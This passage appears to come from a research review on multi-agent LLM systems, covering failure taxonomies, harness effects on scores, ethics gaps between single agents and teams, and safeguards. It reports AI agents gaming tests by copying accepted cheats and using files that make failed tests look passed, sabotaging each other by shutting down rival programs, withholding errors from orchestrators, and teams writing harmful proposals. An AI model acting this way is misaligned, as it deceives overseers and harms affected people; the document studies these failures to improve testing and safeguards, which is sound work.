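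### Whether better models remove the failures

A larger model can often do for itself what Mingbird does for a small one, which suggests that harnesses will matter less as models improve. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument to the contrary. Six experts read 150 logs of multi-agent systems and derived a taxonomy, MAST, with 14 failure modes in three groups. Three annotators then labelled 15 logs and agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model, whose agreement with the experts was 0.77, labelled 1,642 logs from seven systems.

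| Group | Failure modes, with their share of all labelled failures |
|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
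| Verification (24%) | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not be enough to remove these failures. They compare the systems to organizations, which can fail disastrously even when their members are capable. To test whether design helps, they changed the design of ChatDev, a simulated software company, without changing its model. Clearer roles raised its success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%. A workflow that repeated until a senior agent was satisfied with the reviews raised it to 40.6%.

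That is a gain of 15.6 points, or five more programs out of 32, but the system still failed most of the time. The repeated workflow could also use more computation. In another system, AG2, a similar rearrangement raised scores on mathematics problems by 4.6 points with GPT-4o and by less than one point with GPT-4. These tests show that design can help, but they do not show that the failures would have remained with a better model.

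A MAST group name such as "misalignment between agents" describes what happened in the log but doesn't establish the cause, since another model might have behaved differently in the same system. Cemri and colleagues also chose to focus on patterns that better design could improve, so their 44% for system design is not an estimate of how many failures design causes.

Their own data show how much the labels depend on the model. They ran two open models in ChatDev and in MetaGPT and counted the failures in 100 runs of each pairing:

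| Failure mode | ChatDev, CodeLlama-7B | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | MetaGPT, CodeLlama-7B | MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting off the task | 76 | 9 | 57 | 0 |
| Restarting the conversation | 50 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Ignoring another agent | 42 | 2 | 40 | 12 |
| Not recognizing that the task is finished | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Stopping too early | 25 | 1 | 26 | 47 |

The stronger model removed most of the failures in the three of these rows that concern coordination, without any change to the system. But it hardly helped ChatDev recognize when a task was finished. That failure became rare only when MetaGPT used the stronger model. MetaGPT also stopped too early more often with the stronger model than with the weaker one.

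The other models in the study were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now old. Newer models still make some of the same mistakes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to three of them and found incorrect checking in 66% of failed runs with Gemini-3-Flash, 83% with Kimi-K2 and 94% with GPT-OSS-120B. The rates in successful runs were lower, at 14%, 43% and 50%. Repeated steps were common in both kinds of run (71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash), so that label may often describe ordinary exploration.

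#### Do harness differences shrink?

If better models make up for weak harnesses, the gap between harnesses should narrow as models improve. The results that Guo and colleagues collected for SWE-bench Verified fit this prediction. Across open harnesses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% and GPT-4o from 23.2% to 38.8%. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged from 73.2%, scored by the older Opus 4, to 77.6%. With Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8% and the much larger OpenHands 77.6%.

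The gaps between harnesses have stayed wide on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results in at least three harnesses, and the median gap between a model's best and worst results was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6's scores ranged from 58.0% to 76.4%. Neither comparison is a controlled experiment, because the submissions also differed in settings and budgets. The gap also tends to grow with the number of harnesses tried.

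Harness-Bench held the tasks and limits fixed and found that stronger models were less sensitive to the choice of harness. The correlation between a model's average score and the spread of its scores across harnesses was −0.76. The gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score and one of the smaller spreads across harnesses, but the share of tasks it completed in full still varied by 9.1 points. For GLM-5.3, that share varied by 13.5 points. A stronger model may do most of a task in any harness but still depend on the harness to finish it. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness once, so part of these gaps is noise.

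Zhang and colleagues argue that better models cannot remove the problem. They say that a model receives only the context that the harness builds, including any record of earlier steps, so the harness must handle recovery from errors. Their point about information is sound, for the same reason as Heng's theorem. Their point about recovery is weaker, because a model with only a command line can write notes to a file, run the tests and try again. This may be why mini-SWE-agent does so well. Zhang and colleagues also point out that developers have made harnesses more complex as models improved, but that may reflect harder tasks as much as a continuing need.

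### Whether the harness changes which model looks best

Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses and compared how each pair of models ranked in each pair of harnesses. The order reversed in six of the nine comparisons. That is the most possible with three harnesses, but three equally good models would produce 4.5 reversals on average by chance. Two of the six reversals depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness, a difference of one attempt out of 200.

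In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested compliance with banking rules in a simulated bank, using preregistered hypotheses. Four models each handled 156 cases in five harnesses. One Qwen model ranked first (93.6% correct) when a second copy reviewed each action, and last (82.1%) when it had to search for the bank's rules. Another model's score varied by only 1.9 points. The overall test for interaction between model and harness gave p = 0.07, so Huyut treats the changes in rank as a warning about tests that use a single harness.

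Changing the harness is less likely to displace a model with a clear lead. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average on the general tasks in six of the seven harnesses, but five different models came second in those six. The choice of harness can therefore determine how models with similar scores rank.

The ranking of harnesses can also change with the model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

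### Failures with more than one remedy

OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B shows that it is not always possible to say whether the model or the harness matters more. The model sometimes wrote responses longer than the limit. Claude Code asked it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. A model that wrote shorter responses would probably have avoided many of these failures, and so would a harness that asked for the rest. The failures depended on both, so they cannot be blamed on either one alone or divided between them.

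Huyut's agents had a similar problem with dates. In all five harnesses, they had to count the days themselves, and they often let customers cancel a loan after the 14-day limit. The reviewer did not help, probably because it was the same model and miscounted in the same way. Huyut concluded that no harness can compensate when the model can't compute a rule. But a few lines of ordinary code could count the days, so a different harness could remove this failure just as a better model could.

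A missing function or a bad fit in the harness can lower a score by tens of points, and a score reported without naming the harness is incomplete. There isn't enough evidence, however, to claim that design generally explains more of the variance than the model does. MedicalHarness and the small differences between established harnesses on software repairs support the emphasis on the model, but they don't show that harness work is unnecessary, because the established harnesses already reflect years of it. Matching the harness to the model has a measurable but modest benefit. In Harness-Bench, choosing a separate harness for each model raised the share of fully completed new tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points compared with using the best single harness for all models, and left the average score almost unchanged.

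An experiment to separate the effects of system design and the model would run several generations of models in minimal and established harnesses, with the same tasks and budgets and no access to the answers. It would repeat every pairing of model and harness, and connect each harness to the tasks equally well. It would also need many tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* estimates that one run on 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. Detecting half that difference would take about four times as many tasks.

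Testing the conjecture of Cemri and colleagues requires tracking specific failures, not only scores. Researchers could take a system with a frequent failure, such as not recognizing that a task is finished, and run both its original design and a repaired one with an older and a newer model. The conjecture is wrong for that failure if the newer model removes it in the original design, and right if the failure persists until somebody repairs the design. The test should include harder tasks for the newer model, since the failure might otherwise disappear only because the original tasks had become easy.

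## Whether aligned components make an aligned system

A pipeline can score well and still behave in ways its developers did not intend. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish behavior specifications, which state how their models should act and what they should refuse to do. A model is aligned, as the term is used here, if it follows its specification. Developers mostly test alignment with one model and one user. A team of aligned models could be safer than a single one because its members can catch each other's lapses, or less safe because no member sees the whole task.

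*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same model, using the same 12 tasks for both. In ten of the tasks, the agents were consultants writing a proposal for a client. Each client's request was based on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In one, a bank wants to earn more from its most profitable borrowers, who are often lower-income or minority customers who refinance or pay late fees. Each team's members had different roles and emailed each other, and one of them wrote the proposal.

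In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coders who approved each other's work. One program decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The other recommended news articles from a collection that included false stories. In both tasks, the business goal conflicted with the ethical one.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored 0.55 higher for business value and 0.48 lower for ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences were smaller in the programming tasks, where the teams' ethics scores were about 0.15 lower.

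Language models graded the proposals, using an ethics rubric based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's specification for its models. Single agents refused more often than teams, and refusals scored almost full marks for ethics, but this explains only part of the gap. On the rubric's original scale from 1 to 7, single agents led by 2.92 points, and by 2.27 when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. The gap also remained within individual scenarios. In one about selling painkillers, single agents that wrote a proposal averaged 5.16 and teams averaged 3.42.

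Human raters found the same difference between single agents and teams as the model graders did. Crowdworkers rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams. They were asked to judge what would happen if the client carried out the plan, not how carefully it was worded. They gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the model graders gave 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not experts in ethics.

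### How a team loses constraints and objections

For the bank, one agent working alone refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed transparent loans and financial education instead. A team proposed looking for customers in zip codes with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

Shen and colleagues read the agents' transcripts and found that dividing the task had narrowed what each agent considered. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that only had to search the web or project revenue usually did not. A revenue forecast harms nobody by itself, so an agent can write one without obviously breaking its specification. If the manager leaves the ethical constraint out of the assignment, the agent may never consider it.

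When a team of agents built a news recommender, one agent wrote documentation that listed limiting misinformation as a goal, while another wrote code that ranked the articles most likely to be misinformation first. Misinformation made up 88% of the top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. The coding agent may have misunderstood the program's purpose, since that ranking would make sense in a list for moderators to check. A team can therefore violate a specification through poor coordination, even if no agent chose to put getting views ahead of accuracy.

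Smaller subtasks can also make a harmful plan harder to recognize. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested an orchestrator running GPT-5 that gave instructions to an agent operating a computer, using 80 tasks that had all led to unsafe outcomes in earlier runs. The orchestrator blocked 5 tasks when each subtask was limited to two steps. It blocked 15 of the 80 when the limit was 20 steps, because it had to write out a fuller plan, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money.

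Information can also get lost on the way back to the orchestrator. In a case from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a search agent could not open a page because the site blocked automated visitors. The agent did not report this, so the orchestrator kept making requests that hit the same block.

Some agents in the consultancy teams reported their concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The agent that wrote the proposal therefore heard mainly from those who had cooperated. In a programming team, a coder proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked another coder to approve it. The second coder had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the proposal. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests without checking whether the new work conflicted with their own.

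Groups can overlook information that only one member has, even when ethics is not involved. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other Claude models.

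Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tried to measure how much of the gap comes from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. They repeated the two programming tasks with a manager and eight coders. For each run, they recorded whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Across five Claude models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the teams' programs. Adjusting for those three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points.

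This fits the idea that agents in a team stay within their own assignments. But the three behaviors were not randomized, so the analysis does not prove that they caused the gap. On the news task, they accounted for only 16% of it.

### Whether a better model closes the gap

Shen and colleagues repeated their tests with Claude Opus 4.5. To separate a general improvement from a change in the gap, they fitted the formula

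$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 TN$$

where $T$ is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and $N$ is 1 for the newer model and 0 for the older one. For the consultancy tasks, they also adjusted for differences between scenarios. The team's gap is $\beta_1$ with Opus 4.1 and $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ with Opus 4.5, while $\beta_2$ is the change in the single agent's score. The ethics results were:

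| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 | Change for single agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.066 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.024 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.213 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap in consultancy and sepsis treatment. In news recommendation, it improved single agents and teams equally, so the gap stayed the same. An Opus 4.5 team scored 0.07 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent, so the upgrade made the team safer. But a developer who tested only a single Opus 4.5 agent would still have overestimated the team's score by 0.14.

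Results from other models give even less reason to expect that upgrades will solve the problem. The table shows how far the teams' safety scores fell below those of single agents in the tests by Srinivasan and colleagues:

| Model | Sepsis treatment | News recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 points |
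| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 17 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave on another. The gap also depends on the team. Shen and colleagues had found a gap of about 15 points for Opus 4.1 on the sepsis task with a differently organized team.

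Newer models handle some conflicts better. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents began to sabotage each other, for instance by shutting down the others' programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.

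#### Other developers' models and the limits of the scores

Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap between single agents and teams running OpenAI's models. With GPT-4.1, both had low ethics scores. Teams running GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so their results reflect weak coordination skills. Claude's constitution is also not the standard for these models. Under a rubric based on OpenAI's own specification, single agents and teams differed in only some scenarios, and it is unknown whether OpenAI trained these models to follow that specification.

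The programming scores do not rely on graders, but they measure a choice between two goals that no program could meet at once. In the version by Srinivasan and colleagues, treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them brings the average cost to at least $1,445. A program that stays within the budget can treat only 14 patients, so it misses at least half the cases.

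A lower safety score therefore means that the team gave more weight to the budget. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as the standard because it considers the whole problem, but a single agent doesn't always choose well. In tests by Shen and colleagues, most single agents running Opus 4.5 wrote programs that treated everyone by default. Such a program catches every case but does not help a hospital decide whom to treat.

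Studies also disagree about how much the arrangement of a team matters. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that it matters more than the alignment of the individual models, because changing the order in which agents speak can change the outcome. Shen and colleagues, however, found that arrangement had only small effects across 90 consultancy teams. In the later programming tests, the arrangement (a single agent, a plain team or a team with added safeguards) explained 16% of the variance in sepsis scores, compared with 5% for the model. On the news task, it explained 6%, compared with 24% for the model.

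### How cheating spreads

Agents can also learn from each other to break a rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated.

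In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier programs, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating program labelled accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The record creates a feedback loop. When one agent's cheat passes the faulty test, the check labels it accepted and teammates see it in the record. They write similar code, which the check also accepts, so later agents see more accepted cheats. In an experiment with GPT-5.6 Terra, 17% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats, 58% when it contained one and 68% when it contained three.

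Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. In another experiment, adding a line that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Agents probably kept cheating because the record still showed how to pass the test, while every honest program had failed it.

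Warnings worked better if they came early. When a chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record said it had been accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled work of six neighbors. With one planted cheater at the start, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12%.

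It is less clear whether the habit lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one). But the difference largely disappeared when a new agent continued from written notes, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem.

Most of these experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna and began with a cheat planted by the researchers. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained one. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports a different ranking. The researchers trained small models that learned to cheat, then took code these models had written for other tasks and showed it to models without this training. One trick was a file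 that made failed tests appear as passes. Claude Opus 4.7 used such tricks in 52% to 85% of its programs, depending on how many examples it saw, and GPT-5.5 used them in less than 1%. The models and the cheats differed between the two studies, so neither supports a general ranking of developers.

#### When copying grows or dies out

Hu and colleagues worked out when cheating spreads down a chain of agents, each of which sees $k$ accepted programs from the agent before it. Let $x$ be the small share of those programs that cheat. The chance of seeing exactly one cheat is about $kx$. If the agent copies it with probability $\theta$, about $kx\theta$ of its attempts cheat. Let $u$ be the share of attempts that pass when the agent sees no cheats. The next share of cheats among accepted programs is then roughly $Rx$, where

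$$R = \frac{k\theta}{u}$$

Cheating spreads if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if $R$ is below 1. Suppose each agent sees five programs and, when only one of them is a cheat, copies it 10% of the time. If agents solve 80% of the problems honestly, $R$ is 0.63, and a 2% share of cheats falls to about 0.5% after three steps. On harder problems, where agents solve only 30% honestly, $R$ is 1.67 and the same share rises to about 9%. Cheating spreads more easily when honest solutions are rare because there are fewer of them to dilute the cheats.

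An orchestrator can make this worse even if it doesn't cheat. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, several orchestrators gave more tasks to an agent trained to cheat than to the same model without that training, probably because the cheating agent had passed more tests. More of its code may then reach the other agents.

### Safeguards for teams

The opposing view is that a team makes room for safeguards that a single agent lacks. There is some evidence for this. In the open-ended research projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the main agent caught all five false reports from its subagents. The newer experiments test several other safeguards, while some remain proposals:

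| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A safety document that every coder receives | Tested: modest, inconsistent benefit |
| A reviewer who must approve each part | Tested: unreliable, even with safety instructions |
| Making every coder responsible for the whole system's safety | Tested: unreliable |
| A safety lead who can change any part | Tested: often helps, but varies with the model and task |
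| A safety lead and a safety document together | Tested: the most reliable combination |
| A separate verifier that blocks suspected cheats | Tested: stops most cheats but also rejects some honest work |
| Hidden tests before the system labels work accepted | Proposed by Vaid |
| Removing rejected cheats from the shared record | Proposed by Vaid |
| Making every worker enforce the orchestrator's hard constraints | Proposed in *SARC* |

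The last proposal comes from *SARC* (2026), a design for controlling agents through the software around them. *SARC* argues that a rule that binds an orchestrator has little force if a worker can take the forbidden action on the orchestrator's behalf. The safety document is the closest tested equivalent, but it informs the coders without enforcing anything.

The reviewers in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues could hold up a part until they were satisfied, but this authority was not enough. Telling them to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. The safety lead, by contrast, was an agent responsible for the finished system, and it could correct any file, whoever had written it.

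A team with the right safeguards can match or exceed an ordinary single agent on some tasks. On the sepsis task, adding a safety lead and a document to a plain team raised the share of cases caught by 32 points, while replacing the team with a single agent raised it by 24. On the news task, the single agent did better, raising the safety score by 12.4 points compared with 8.5 for the two safeguards.

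A fair comparison also has to allow for the extra safety instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues ran single agents with and without two added sentences about their responsibility for safety. On the sepsis task, the teams with both safeguards scored near the top of the range for these single agents, about as well as a well-instructed single agent. The safeguards also tend to raise spending, because the two goals conflict and a team that catches more sepsis cases will usually spend more.

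### Testing the team as a whole

The results from all three research groups support testing the complete system, not only its models. Developers rarely do this before releasing a model. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson looked for such tests in system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. As of August 2026, the only one was Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, apart from some basic tests of what groups of Claude Opus 5 agents can do.

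A useful test would give the same tasks to one agent and to the actual team, with the handoffs and permissions it will have in use. It would need many runs. The sepsis scores in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.27, so with 30 runs of each arrangement the margin of error for the difference is about 14 points. That is enough runs to detect a gap of 35 points but not one of 5. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take more than 220 runs of each. The worst runs need to be checked separately, because a good average can include a few programs that miss most of the patients.

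The test should also let agents see each other's graded work if they will be able to see it in deployment. GPT-5.6 Luna would have looked mostly honest in a test where each agent worked alone.
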